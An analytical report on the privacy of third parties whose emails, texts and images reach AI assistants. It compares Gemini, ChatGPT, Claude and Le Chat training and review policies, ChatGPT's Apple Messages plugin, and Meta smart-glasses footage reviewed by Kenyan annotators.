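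The people who sued Google over Gmail scanning obtained a three-year promise that it would not scan emails for advertisements. *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026) reported on 23 October 2026 that Google had updated its privacy policy to allow it to personalize advertisements using information shared through Personal Intelligence. Google does not do this with Gmail by default, but connecting Gmail to certain Google services could change that. On 26 October, Google still said that it did not use chats in the Gemini app to show advertisements. A correspondent who objected to the old scanning therefore has reason to care whether Ben has connected his mailbox to Search.

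### ChatGPT's exclusion and its exceptions

In August 2026 OpenAI said that it did not train its general-purpose models on what ChatGPT fetches from a connected Google app, or on any "derivations of that data", which include the summaries and excerpts that Google trains on. This rule appears stricter than Google's, but it does not cover conversations that users submit as feedback, material that they copy, paste or upload, or data "included in ChatGPT's response".

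The exception for responses removes a large part of the protection, because people connect a mailbox to get its contents in responses. If ChatGPT tells Ben that Ana has bad news, OpenAI may train on that sentence. If he then asks what she wrote and ChatGPT quotes all three lines, OpenAI may train on those too.

The exclusion still protects text that the model reads but leaves out of its answer. Suppose Ben asks who to call this weekend, and the assistant reads Ana's email about her diagnosis and replies, "Ana, she would probably like to hear from you." Under OpenAI's rule, the reply may enter the training data, but the diagnosis does not. Under Google's rule, an excerpt containing the diagnosis may also enter the training data if Gemini used it to reach that answer.

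If Ben pastes the email into the chat to get help with a reply, OpenAI treats Ana's words as something he supplied, even though the Gmail connection would have fetched the same words. There is some logic in this distinction, because Ben chooses which message to paste, whereas by connecting Gmail he shares thousands without looking at them, although Ana takes part in neither decision.

All of this depends on a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, dated 13 March 2026, says the company trains on conversations with ChatGPT unless the user opts out, so the setting is on by default. The table shows how the setting interacts with the exceptions.

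| How ChatGPT obtained or used Ana's words | Training setting on | Training setting off |
|---|---|---|
| It fetched her email but left it out of the reply | OpenAI does not train on it | OpenAI does not train on it |
| It included her words in the reply | OpenAI may train on them | OpenAI does not train on them |
| Ben pasted or uploaded her email | OpenAI may train on it | OpenAI does not train on it in new conversations |
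| Ben rated the conversation | OpenAI may train on it, including the fetched email | Unclear |

The last cell is unclear because two of OpenAI's statements seem to conflict. OpenAI says that with the setting off, it will not use app data to improve its models, even if the data appear in a conversation. Read literally, that covers rated conversations. But OpenAI also lists feedback as an exception, without saying that the exception depends on the setting. A user who wants to keep a friend's email out of training would be wise to turn the setting off and not rate the conversation.

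The exclusion may also depend on where Ben keeps his mail. OpenAI describes these limits as specific to Google data, and its *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* states that other providers may follow different rules. If Ben used Outlook, the general training setting would apply to "eligible conversation content", and Ana could not rely on the promise about Google apps. OpenAI's promise probably reflects, in part, conditions that Google imposes on outside companies. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports that in late November 2026 Google announced new controls on how AI assistants access Gmail, and that business customers and developers objected. A mailbox host can thus set terms for other companies' assistants, which a correspondent cannot do.

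ChatGPT can also process Ana's email before Ben asks anything, because some users can set up a task that responds to new Gmail messages, such as those from a particular sender. ChatGPT's Memory feature carries information from one conversation to the next. If Ben has it on, ChatGPT may save a fact from Ana's email, although OpenAI blocks this for some sources. Disconnecting Gmail does not delete existing chats or saved memories.

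When Ben deletes a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from his account.

### Claude and Le Chat

With its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic began requiring users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether to allow training on their chats. It keeps new or resumed chats for five years if they agree and applies a 30-day retention period if they refuse. It says it filters or obscures sensitive data and will not use deleted conversations for future training.

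In December 2026 Anthropic listed three kinds of user conversation that it may train on: those that users have opted to share, those they have submitted as feedback, and those it has flagged for violating its usage policy. A friend's news about an illness is unlikely to be flagged, so whether Anthropic may train on it depends mostly on whether Ben has opted to share his conversations or has rated the one that contains it.

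Neither document contains a separate rule for email that Claude fetches through a connector (a link to an outside service). An email that Ben pastes into the chat is clearly an input, and Claude's summary is clearly an output. The fetched original is harder to classify, because Ben did not enter it and Claude did not write it. If Ben has refused training, the classification matters little unless he rates an answer. If he has agreed, it determines whether Anthropic may train on all three lines or only on what Claude wrote about them.

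Mistral has the simplest rule for connected mail. Mistral AI's *Do you use my Connectors data for training?*, as it stood in April 2026, says that the company never trains on data that Le Chat accesses through connectors to fulfil a request. The rule covers Gmail and Outlook on every plan, including the free one. Mistral may train on text that people enter themselves on the Free, Pro and Student plans, unless they opt out, but not on the Team and Enterprise plans.

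Ana's email would therefore not be used for training if Le Chat fetched it, but it might be if Ben pasted it. Mistral does not explain how it treats a reply that quotes her. Its use of "never" suggests that the quotation is excluded too, but the page defines conversation data by what users enter and does not mention the assistant's answers or ratings. The page had also not been updated for more than six months. Google's 2023 promise was just as firm, and readers can no longer rely on it to know what happens in Gemini.

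### Ana's email under each policy

The next table covers a case in which Ben connects a personal Gmail account, asks what he has missed and receives a summary that mentions Ana, but does not rate the answer.

| | Gemini | ChatGPT | Claude | Le Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the rules | June to November 2026 | March and August 2026 | 2025 and December 2026 | April 2026 |
| Read by the assistant | If relevant to Ben's question | If relevant to his question, or on arrival if he has set up a task for new mail | If his request calls for it | Only to carry out his request |
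| Seen by a reviewer | Possibly, since people review a subset | The rules for Google apps do not address this | Possibly, if Anthropic uses the chat for training | The connector rules do not address this |
| Used in training | Possibly, as a summary or excerpt, or whole if it is short | Only what appears in the reply, and only with the training setting on | Only if Ben has allowed training; no separate rule for fetched mail | No, though the rules do not mention quotations in replies |
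| Kept how long | 18 months by default; up to three years after review | Up to 30 days after Ben deletes the chat, with exceptions | 30 days, or five years if Ben has allowed training | The connector rules give no period |
| Who can stop it | Ben, by not connecting Gmail or by deleting the chat before review | Ben, by turning the setting off | Ben, by refusing training | Mistral already excludes connector data; Ben can opt out for text he enters |

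Ben appears throughout the last row because he has the account and controls its settings. Ana has some legal rights against the companies, depending on where she lives. Anthropic's policy covers people who, like Ana, are not registered users. It lists rights to find out what data the company holds, to have the data corrected or deleted, and to object to their use. Anthropic warns that requests involving training data are complex, and that it may decline a request if it has a lawful reason.

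Google also accepts objections. Where European Union or British law applies, Google relies on legitimate interests to improve its services with Gemini data, and describes these as the interests of Google and its users. It mentions "personal data about others" under the same legal ground, but only for carrying out a request, such as summarizing an email from a named contact. A published notice does not have to show how the company weighed Ana's interests against its own, but Google's explanation includes no reason why it may use her email to help train a model after answering Ben.

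Her rights are also hard to use, since she would first have to know which assistant Ben uses and that it had read her message.

### What one press of a rating button changes

When Ben presses thumbs-down because Gemini has confused Ana with her sister, he allows reviewers to read more of his email. Google stated in June 2026 that after a user submits feedback, human reviewers may also see some of the user's Gmail inbox. Without the feedback, they would see material that Gemini had drawn from relevant emails. Because the statement refers to the inbox itself, it could include messages from people who had nothing to do with Ben's question.

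The effect is larger if Ben has tried to keep his chats private. Suppose he has turned off Keep Activity, which also disconnects Gmail. In the morning, he uploads a screenshot of Ana's email and asks how to reply. Google keeps this chat for 72 hours and does not train on it, although people may still review it for safety. That evening, he gives a thumbs-down to a bad pasta recipe. According to Google, the feedback can include the last 24 hours of his chats and any content in them, such as uploads. Google's teams review this material, may use it to develop the company's machine learning, and may keep it for up to three years. Ben's feedback on the recipe could therefore extend the storage of Ana's email from three days to as long as three years.

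Rating a ChatGPT reply lifts the exclusion for connected Google data. Without a rating, OpenAI could train only on what appeared in the reply, but the exception for feedback covers the conversation, so the fetched email may become available for training even if ChatGPT never quoted it. With Claude, a rating has the greatest effect if Ben has refused training. His chats would normally fall under the 30-day retention period, but Anthropic keeps what he submits as feedback for five years and may train on it. Mistral's rules on connectors do not mention ratings.

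Developers need the original email to check a summary that someone has reported as wrong. Someone who complains about an answer also expects the company to look into it, so a rating is better evidence of Ben's permission to use his own words than a setting he may never have seen.

An assistant's worst mistakes often involve bystanders. In its launch post for Personal Intelligence, Google warned that Gemini may struggle with changes in relationships, "like divorces", and asked users to press thumbs-down when it made inaccurate or far-fetched connections. A user who does this after a bad answer about a divorce may send a former spouse's messages to reviewers. The request does not mention that reviewers could then see part of the user's inbox.

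A company could limit this by showing Ben which emails a report would include and letting him leave them out. He could then report the bad recipe without sending anything of Ana's. If he reported the mistake about her sister, he would at least know that he was passing on something Ana had told him, and he could describe the error in his own words instead.

### The warning about confidential material

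Google warns users not to connect apps that contain "confidential information that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". A similar warning about training also covers personal information.

The warning works reasonably well for some people. A therapist who keeps clients' messages in a personal Gmail account should understand from it that Gemini is unsuitable, because she knows what kind of mail she receives and can infer from her professional duties what her clients would want.

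The warning is about what Ben would not want a reviewer to see. He may not mind if a stranger in another country reads about somebody else's illness, but Ana, who told him about it in confidence, may mind a great deal. Google's privacy notice is better on recordings, because it includes an instruction to get permission before recording other people in a live conversation with Gemini. The warning about connected apps has no similar reminder about the people who wrote the emails.

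Even a considerate user would find the warning hard to follow. Ben connects Workspace as a whole, including Gmail, Calendar, Drive and several other services, so he has to decide in advance and can't choose message by message. If he connected it in March, when his inbox held nothing more sensitive than invoices, and Ana writes in October, her email becomes available to Gemini without a new decision by him. To respect her confidence, he would have to disconnect Workspace before asking his next question, and he might not know her email was there until it appeared in one of Gemini's answers.

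If everyone took the warning literally, hardly anyone could use the feature, because almost every personal mailbox contains personal information. *Der Nachtrag in Klammern* points out that a mailbox assistant is most useful for the things people regard as confidential, such as bills, contracts and letters from doctors. Google advertises Personal Intelligence as a way to make use of such a mailbox, so it can hardly expect most users to keep theirs disconnected.

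Google's warning, like Otter's policy on meetings, leaves users to protect other people's confidences. Ben is less able to do this than a meeting host, because his mailbox includes messages from people he has not heard from in years, and he would have to explain to them a review process that Google describes only in general terms.

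## ChatGPT's access to Apple Messages

Suppose Ana had texted Ben about her diagnosis instead of emailing him. Until the summer of 2026, ChatGPT would normally have seen her text only if Ben pasted it into a chat or uploaded a screenshot. On 20 August, OpenAI released an optional plugin that lets ChatGPT search the whole history of Apple's Messages app on a Mac.

### What the plugin reads and sends

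According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), the plugin covers iMessage, SMS and RCS, the newer standard that is replacing SMS. It can also write and send replies. It needs a Mac with an Apple chip, and it works in ChatGPT Work and Codex, the parts of the desktop app for longer tasks and programming, but not in regular chats. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* lists some prompts OpenAI suggests, such as finding birthdays in old messages and adding them to a calendar.

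By default, the user has to approve each message and its recipients. The user can also choose to always allow sending in a particular conversation, according to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* reported that OpenAI acknowledges a defect that may keep the approval request from appearing during certain tasks. Ana could therefore get a reply about her illness that Ben had neither written nor read.

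To use the plugin, Ben has to give ChatGPT access to his contacts' names, permission to operate other programs, and a permission called Full Disk Access. Proton, a Swiss company that sells a rival assistant, points out that Full Disk Access also covers Mail, Safari history and local backups. macOS would not stop a later version of ChatGPT from using the permission for more than messages, though Proton does not allege that ChatGPT reads those files now.

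Messages keeps its database on the Mac's disk, where any program with the right permissions can read it. Apple did not build a special connection for the plugin.

### What leaves the Mac

*ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) gives OpenAI's account of how the plugin handles this archive. Installing it does not upload or index the messages. ChatGPT reads them only when a user's request specifically calls for them, and it stores the resulting conversation on the Mac by default. If the user chooses to store the conversation in the cloud, any message content in it stays there until the user deletes it, under the same rules as the rest of the conversation. The message content may also inform ChatGPT's Memories.

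Ben might choose the cloud simply because he wants to continue the conversation on his phone. According to OpenAI's July release notes, *ChatGPT Business* (2026), Work conversations in the cloud sync across devices, while local ones stay on the computer.

Storing a conversation locally is different from processing it locally. The large models behind ChatGPT run in data centres, so when Ben asks for a summary of his thread with Ana, ChatGPT almost certainly sends her words to OpenAI's servers. The Next Web criticized OpenAI for not stating in the release notes which parts of a conversation it sends. The law firm Holland & Hart wrote in *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?* that OpenAI says it both processes and stores message content locally by default. But Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Make ChatGPT talk to your friends and family*, a newsletter for journalists, warns that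 OpenAI processes the conversation whenever somebody uses ChatGPT.

Neither OpenAI's release note nor its help page *Plugins in ChatGPT* contains a rule on whether messages can be used for training or human review, though OpenAI does have a rule, with exceptions, against training on data from connected Google apps. That leaves its general policy, under which it trains on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Proton concludes from this policy that OpenAI can train on message content from users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans.

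Proton's conclusion is plausible for conversations in the cloud. It is less certain for local ones, because OpenAI can't train on text it hasn't kept. Ana's text would not reach a training set from a local conversation if OpenAI's assurance about local storage covers every copy, including temporary logs, but it might if the assurance covers only the saved chat history. It is also unclear what happens to a local conversation when Ben rates an answer.

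OpenAI's older page, *How is data retained in the macOS app?*, states that Mac chats follow the same retention rules as web chats, which does not help here. The page predates the plugin and probably describes an earlier app.

Apple has obtained clearer terms for a different product, the built-in extension that lets its devices pass some requests to ChatGPT. According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, OpenAI must not train on requests from people who use the extension without a ChatGPT account. Apple could negotiate that condition because the requests pass through its software. The plugin bypasses Apple, so no similar agreement covers Ana.

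### The objection on behalf of correspondents

Sataua interviewed Paul Walsh, a security expert, who called the plugin "one of the most dangerous things I have seen in technology". He said that if he installed it, the people he messaged "will never know that I have a third party inside that application". They also can't refuse it access to their messages. In a group chat, one participant can expose everything the others have written, including messages from people who chose the service because they thought it was private.

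Another OpenAI tool, Computer Use, lets ChatGPT's software operate a Mac as a person would. OpenAI's *Complete tasks from messages* warns that opening a thread this way marks it as read. If Ben has read receipts switched on, Ana could be misled into thinking he had read her news when only the software had opened it.

Dave Richardson of the mobile security company Lookout told Sataua that Walsh's comparison with spyware was "a little too strong". Spyware takes information without the user's permission, whereas the Messages feature is off by default and Ben has to grant access. Richardson is right that "spyware" is too strong a word, but he addresses only Ben's permission. The two cases are more alike for Ana, who gets no notice in either.

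OpenAI's point that ChatGPT reads only on request is more useful to her, because most of Ben's old conversations will remain unread if he never asks about them. But Ben's request doesn't have to name her or even mention messages. OpenAI says on its help page that ChatGPT automatically uses installed plugins when they are relevant. If Ben asks what he has missed this week, ChatGPT could reasonably treat his texts as relevant and read hers.

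### One archive and 2,949 other people

Few sources show how many people one user's decision can affect, but *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, November 2026), a University of Illinois study, gives a count for one man. It describes a system that imitated the paper's lead author in text chats, using messages he had exchanged between 2013 and 2024. His archive contained 434,085 messages in 4,637 conversations with 2,949 other people. He had sent 38.9% of the messages, and the others had written about 265,000.

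These figures overstate what the Apple plugin could reach, because the archive came from six platforms and almost two-thirds of the messages were from Facebook Messenger. iMessage supplied about 77,000 messages in roughly 1,300 conversations. Nearly as many conversations came from the dating apps Tinder and Hinge, which let the archive's owner download only his own side. He was 29 and had used dating apps, so someone else's archive might look very different.

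Half of the conversations contained five messages or fewer, so he probably knew many of the 2,949 people only slightly and could hardly have tracked them down years later to ask for permission.

Only the lead author saw other people's messages, and the raw text never left his device. He filtered out sensitive conversations by hand, removed links and pictures, replaced each sender's name with a code and deleted the list that matched codes to names. He then uploaded the messages to Google's cloud, under paid terms that bar Google from using prompts or responses to improve its products. A person checked the system's replies to keep them from leaking private information, and the team destroyed the processed messages when the study ended. The safeguards listed in the paper do not include asking the other people for permission.

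Some of these measures would make an everyday assistant much less useful. If Ben's software had replaced Ana's name with a code and deleted the key, he could not ask it what Ana had written. The software also could not use their shared history to help him reply, because it could not identify which old messages were hers. The Illinois system did not need these functions because it mainly needed examples of how one man writes. Removing names does not hide what a message describes, which may be why he also filtered conversations by hand. Destroying the archive also had a scientific drawback, because nobody can now rerun the system.

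An assistant company could keep names while answering Ben and remove them before review or training. That would preserve most of the plugin's usefulness, but the company would have to remove names from millions of archives as carefully as one researcher did from his own.

### Comparing the plugin with a screenshot

A common reply to Walsh is that Ben could always have taken a screenshot of Ana's message. The Freedom of the Press Foundation makes this point, but also calls the plugin a likely "privacy nightmare". It says that even contacts who use the encrypted messaging app Signal can store screenshots with any cloud provider, so it thinks the main question is whether the person you are talking to will respect your privacy.

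The comparison is strongest when Ben uploads a single message to ChatGPT. A screenshot of Ana's text would give OpenAI the same words the plugin would, so anyone who objects to the plugin should also object to the screenshot.

The difference in scale is large, though. Copying all 77,000 iMessages in the Illinois archive by screenshot would take nearly 11 hours, at ten messages per screen and five seconds per screenshot, and hardly anyone would do it. With the plugin, Ben makes them all available by approving a few permissions, although ChatGPT then reads only what it selects for each request.

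Having to take a screenshot also protects Ana because Ben must look at her message first, and he may remember that she told him in confidence. When ChatGPT searches years of conversations, it may read messages that Ben has forgotten or never opened, and he has no similar chance to hold one back.

A search can combine what Ana wrote over ten years, while a screenshot preserves only what she wrote on one occasion. The Next Web reported that the plugin can analyse the archive and summarize whom the user talks to and about what. If Ben asked which of his friends seem to be having trouble with money, ChatGPT could name Ana based on several remarks that meant little separately. She never sent him that conclusion, and he might not have reached it himself.

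The recipient usually differs as well. People often send a screenshot to someone they know, such as a sister who can advise on a reply. If Ben does this, he may betray Ana's trust, but he knows who will read it and could explain his choice to her. The plugin sends the text to a company, and neither friend can tell from the company's published rules whether a reviewer might see it.

Walsh judges the sharing of a message by what its sender expects. He said a screenshot is "you breaking that person's trust", which is different from allowing a third party into the conversation. I think the plugin's access is also a breach, but his distinction does match how people treat the two acts.

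Ana knows that a friend might show her message to someone else, and both understand from custom when that is acceptable, but they have no settled custom for software that reads every thread.

The screenshot argument shows that no technical control can protect Ana from a friend determined to share what she wrote. But it doesn't follow that sharing is appropriate whenever it is possible, since Ben could also have read her text aloud on a bus, and that would have been inappropriate.

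### Why encryption does not settle the matter

iMessage uses end-to-end encryption, which means that only the devices at either end can read a message, and neither Apple nor a network operator can read it on the way. RCS conversations increasingly have this protection too, but SMS does not. The plugin does not break the encryption. It reads Ana's message after Ben's Mac has decrypted it, as Ben himself would.

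Encryption stops outsiders from reading Ana's message on its way to Ben, but it doesn't limit what Ben or his software does with it afterwards. In terms of contextual integrity, encryption protects the flow of information from Ana to Ben, but whether Ben or his software should pass it on depends on the norms between Ana and Ben.

Sending the conversation to OpenAI can also weaken the protection of encryption. Walsh calls a copy on OpenAI's servers a potential "side door", because hackers, insiders or the authorities might obtain from OpenAI a conversation that Apple cannot read. The risk is greatest if Ben stores the conversation in the cloud, and much smaller if OpenAI keeps nothing after answering him.

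Where the copy is stored may have legal consequences for some correspondents. Holland & Hart advises lawyers to ask whether the plugin has processed lawyer-client messages, whether it exposed them beyond the device, and whether the client treated them as confidential. The firm calls local processing "reassuring but not dispositive" in an unsettled area of law. It recommends talking to clients about who else can access their devices and avoiding text messages for highly sensitive matters.

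A differently designed assistant could reduce the exposure. In August, the Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote that Apple planned to offer similar features in Siri, using servers designed so that Apple can't see the requests. Ana would still get no notice, but Ben's question would not make her words available to the provider's reviewers.

### Controls that a correspondent could hold

Ben or, on a work computer, his employer controls all of the plugin's settings. Administrators of ChatGPT Business accounts can disable the plugin for their staff. Ana has no such control. Proton suggests that users consider asking their contacts for permission, but whether to ask Ana is up to Ben.

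Apple could label conversations in which a participant has connected an assistant, and could let any participant close the conversation to such software. A label would let Ana decide what to write next, but it would come too late for what she had already sent. It would also reveal something about the software Ben uses to all of his contacts, which he might reasonably consider private. Closing the conversation would work better for Ana, but in a group of twenty, one person could stop the other nineteen from using an assistant to search their own conversation.

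Apple could not easily enforce either control against software that reads the database directly. According to The Next Web, Apple has no obvious way to block the plugin without changing how macOS grants access to the database, which would also break legitimate programs such as backup tools. OpenAI could still choose to respect a mark on a thread. With such a mark, reading the thread would at least require a deliberate decision to ignore her wishes, rather than happening unnoticed.

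In April 2025, Meta's WhatsApp introduced a partial form of refusal called Advanced Chat Privacy. When one participant turns it on, the others cannot export the chat, save its media automatically or use its messages with WhatsApp's own AI features. The setting would have affected the Illinois study, whose lead author used the export function to collect his WhatsApp messages. It applies only within WhatsApp's app, so it cannot stop other programs that manage to read WhatsApp's files on the computer's disk. It also does not prevent screenshots.

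In May 2025, Signal began blocking screen capture by default in its Windows 11 app in response to Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly saves screenshots of a user's activity. Screenshots show a blank area where the messages should be. Ana benefits from this default even if she does not know about it, but Ben can switch it off on his own computer. The block also does not stop a program that reads stored text instead of the screen, which is how the Apple plugin works.

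Users can get around some of these controls lawfully. The Illinois researcher obtained his Facebook and Instagram messages through Meta's download service, which the paper attributes to data protection laws such as the GDPR. When Ben uses his right to see what a company holds about him, he also gets what other people wrote to him, which he can upload to any assistant.

Disappearing messages, which both Signal and WhatsApp offer, are the closest thing to a control over the local copy, because they delete it. If Ana sets a timer of one week, an assistant that Ben installs a year later will normally find nothing from her to read. The timer cannot delete text that software has already copied elsewhere, and Ben also loses the message, including the date her treatment starts.

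## Meta's smart glasses and the annotators in Nairobi

Camera glasses record people who have never met the wearer. On 27 February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Nairobi were viewing intimate images and videos from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*. The glasses have a camera, microphones and a voice assistant, Meta AI, which answers questions about what the wearer is looking at. Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*.

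The workers were annotators at Sama, an outsourcing company. They labelled and described objects in images and videos so that Meta's models could learn to recognize them. They also read transcripts of conversations with the assistant to check its answers.

### What the annotators saw

Several annotators had seen footage of people leaving the bathroom naked, changing clothes or having sex, according to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*. Other recordings showed bank cards or came from wearers watching pornography. Some transcripts concerned crimes, protests or sex. Gioino (2026), in *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*, quotes a worker who had seen people undressing and using the toilet: "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording."

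These accounts come from unnamed workers and do not show what share of the material was intimate. But Meta confirmed that contractors sometimes review what people share with Meta AI, and said it first filters the data to protect people's privacy.

Former Meta employees told the newspapers that software automatically blurs faces in the material annotators receive, and that the company was not supposed to train on sensitive data. The annotators said they could still see some faces. One former employee said the algorithms sometimes miss faces and bodies, especially in difficult lighting. The Next Web later wrote that nobody had anonymized the footage at all, a stronger claim than the annotators or former employees made.

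Blurring software has to find a face before it can hide it. In a video, it has to do so in every frame, and one missed frame may be enough to identify someone. Bedrooms are often dimly lit, so the software may fail most often in the places where people most expect privacy.

### Which uses of the glasses send images to Meta

Meta says that photos and videos are private to users, and that people review only what users share with its AI. A wearer can share an image just by asking a question. UploadVR reports that after an update, the assistant would take a picture in response to questions such as "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?" This made the assistant more useful, but the glasses could also take a picture by accident if they detected "Hey Meta" by mistake. Live AI, a mode for continuous conversation available in the United States and Canada, can also capture video.

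Hamburg's data protection authority, which had intervened against Google in 2019, tested the first generation of the glasses and found few false activations. According to PPC Land (2026), the wake phrase rarely worked for anyone but the wearer. Similar words such as "metamorphosis" occasionally triggered a recording, but the glasses could generally detect the mistake and stop. Still, if each of the millions of pairs sold in 2025 took one unintended picture a year, Meta would receive about 19,000 a day.

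A misheard wake phrase is a more plausible explanation for a stray picture than for a video of people having sex. Some wearers may have forgotten that a Live AI session was running, or shared a video without understanding who might see it. The workers could see what was in a clip but may not have known which feature it came from.

Accounts also differ on what wearers had agreed to. Gioino writes that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. The Decoder reports that Meta asks for active consent before storing voice recordings for product improvement. However, it also reports that users can't turn off the assistant's processing of speech, images and sometimes video, and that Meta may share this data with third parties. PPC Land says that in Europe, Meta has trained on people's interactions with its AI since 2025 unless they object. These accounts could all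 be accurate if the rules vary by country and differ for voice and images, but a wearer would have trouble working that out.

Meta's terms disclose that the company will review interactions with its AI and that this review "can be automated or manual". Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer whom Gioino interviewed, thought this made Meta's legal liability unclear. But he was more worried about the people being filmed, and said "our privacy laws are not designed to protect those people".

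### A wearer, a wife and a passer-by

Headlines about users' intimate moments group together strangers in public, wearers' partners and households, and wearers who unknowingly recorded themselves. A video of a wearer having sex, for example, normally shows another person too.

Most of the clips the workers described seem to come from homes. In one case, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, a man left his glasses recording in a bedroom, where they later filmed a woman, apparently his wife, undressing. The table compares that clip with one showing a wearer's own bank card and an invented one showing a stranger, Ana. She is leaving a clinic when a tourist across the street asks Meta AI to translate the sign above the door.

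| Parameter | The wearer's bank card | The wife undressing | Ana outside the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Meta, from the wearer's own use | Meta, from her husband's glasses | Meta, from a stranger's question |
| Recipient | An annotator at a contractor | An annotator at a contractor | An annotator at a contractor |
| Subject | The wearer | The wife | Ana, though the question was about a sign |
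| Type of information | Payment details | Her body, in her own bedroom | Her appearance and her visit to a clinic |
| Transmission principle | For product improvement, under terms he accepted | For product improvement, under terms he accepted; no notice to her | For product improvement, under terms the tourist accepted; at best a small light |

The wearer has the weakest complaint of the three, but still a reasonable one. People show their bank cards to cashiers to pay, but a contractor who labels images has no such reason to see the number. The wearer at least chose to share the scene if he asked the assistant about a bill on the table, but not if the camera came on by mistake. In either case, he has an account that lets him change some settings and delete recordings.

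The wife's case is the clearest violation. The norms of a marriage may allow her husband to see her undress, but they don't allow him to film her without asking, let alone pass the video to a company. Blurring her face would make her harder to recognize, but a stranger would still see her undress. Meta's interest in the clip is also weak, because a model can learn what a bedroom looks like from pictures of empty bedrooms.

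Ana's case is less clear-cut than the wife's. Anyone on the street could have seen her, and the tourist asked an innocent question. If Meta used the picture only to translate the sign, few people would object. An annotator in Nairobi is unlikely to know her, and blurring would protect her better than it protects the wife. But the picture connects her with a clinic, and the Hamburg authority notes that distinctive clothing or a name badge can identify someone even without a face. Each stranger may lose less privacy than the wife did, but a wearer passes far more strangers in a day than he has people at home.

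Face recognition would make Ana's position much worse. Hamburg's investigators found that the glasses' companion app had database tables for grouping faces, but the tables were empty. PPC Land also reports that in June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the magazine WIRED described software that people could trigger manually to identify someone the glasses had encountered before. Meta changed the software later that month to prevent this.

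### What a passer-by can learn from the recording light

A light on the front of the frame is supposed to warn people that the camera is on. Carleton University says that the camera won't work if the wearer covers the light, and that European regulators have criticized the light for being small.

According to PPC Land, the Hamburg authority found the light practically invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. People could see it only if they stood close and looked straight at the frame. The investigators also got around the sensor meant to prevent wearers from covering the light, using some stickers and paints that hid the light but let in enough daylight to avoid triggering the sensor. The glasses checked the sensor only at the start of a video, so a wearer could cover the light afterwards and continue filming.

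On the first-generation glasses, the light flashes brightly for about a second when the wearer takes a photo, but glows only dimly when the wearer talks to the assistant. On the second generation, it does not come on when the wearer talks to Meta AI about the surroundings.

So the warning is weakest for the use most likely to lead to human review. If the tourist asks the assistant about the sign, an image may go to Meta and then to an annotator, and with the newer glasses Ana sees no light. She may see a flash if the tourist takes an ordinary holiday photo of the clinic's street, although Meta says such photos are private to the user.

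Even a bright, reliable light like the one on Ben's speaker would show Ana only that the device was on, not whether the recording would later be reviewed or used for training. A second colour could signal the use of AI, but only to people who already knew what the colour meant.

The Hamburg authority says that wearers who rely on consent would have to take active steps, such as announcing the recording or wearing a visible sign, and make clear that the data might be sent to Meta AI or used for training. This is feasible at a dinner table, but on a busy street a wearer would have to keep repeating the announcement, and some people would walk past before hearing it.

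### Why Meta ended the contract with Sama

Meta paused its work with Sama in March while, by its own account, it looked into the workers' claims. It ended the contract in April. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. On 16 April, Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy, according to The Next Web. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* says the contract had supported a large share of the company's Nairobi workforce.

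The parties disagree about the reason. According to the BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied that it had consistently met them and that nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, who had spoken to workers on the project, believed Meta wanted to stop them from talking about human review. He called Meta's standards "standards of secrecy". Meta has not answered that allegation.

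The timing fits both explanations, since a company might drop a contractor after such a report because it had found real failings or because it was embarrassed. Meta could have made its account more convincing by naming the standards that Sama failed to meet. If those standards concerned the security of recordings, for example, the people recorded would have good reason to want to know.

Human review did not end with the contract. In its statement about the pause, Meta said that people review AI content to improve its products, "for which we get clear user consent", but the wife and Ana are not users.

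In November, Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported that Sama was winding down and selling its assets.

### Lawsuits and official inquiries

On 4 March, within a week of the Swedish report, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu filed the first American lawsuit, a class action in California against Meta and its partner, the glasses maker Luxottica of America. They argued that Meta had advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" without disclosing that workers in Kenya might see the recordings. Like the Alexa complaint, this claim did little for bystanders, because the company had made them no promises.

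On 31 August, the plaintiffs expanded the case to include people who had never bought or worn the glasses. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) quotes their argument that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data". The caller in the Chipotle case makes a similar argument. *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a broader allegation that no bystander anywhere had any opportunity to consent. That is probably too sweeping, because some wearers may have explained the training to their families, but it is hard to see how a stranger on the street could have agreed to it. Meta told Hong that it disagreed with the allegations and would fight them.

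More suits followed in September, when more than 70 people who had bought the glasses or appeared in their recordings sued Meta, according to The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026). Sellers (2026), in *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land*, described a 230-page complaint that combines wiretapping and product defect claims.

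Bystanders could find it difficult to prove that they belong to a bystander class. The wife can ask her husband to check his history, but Ana would have to find a tourist she may not have noticed.

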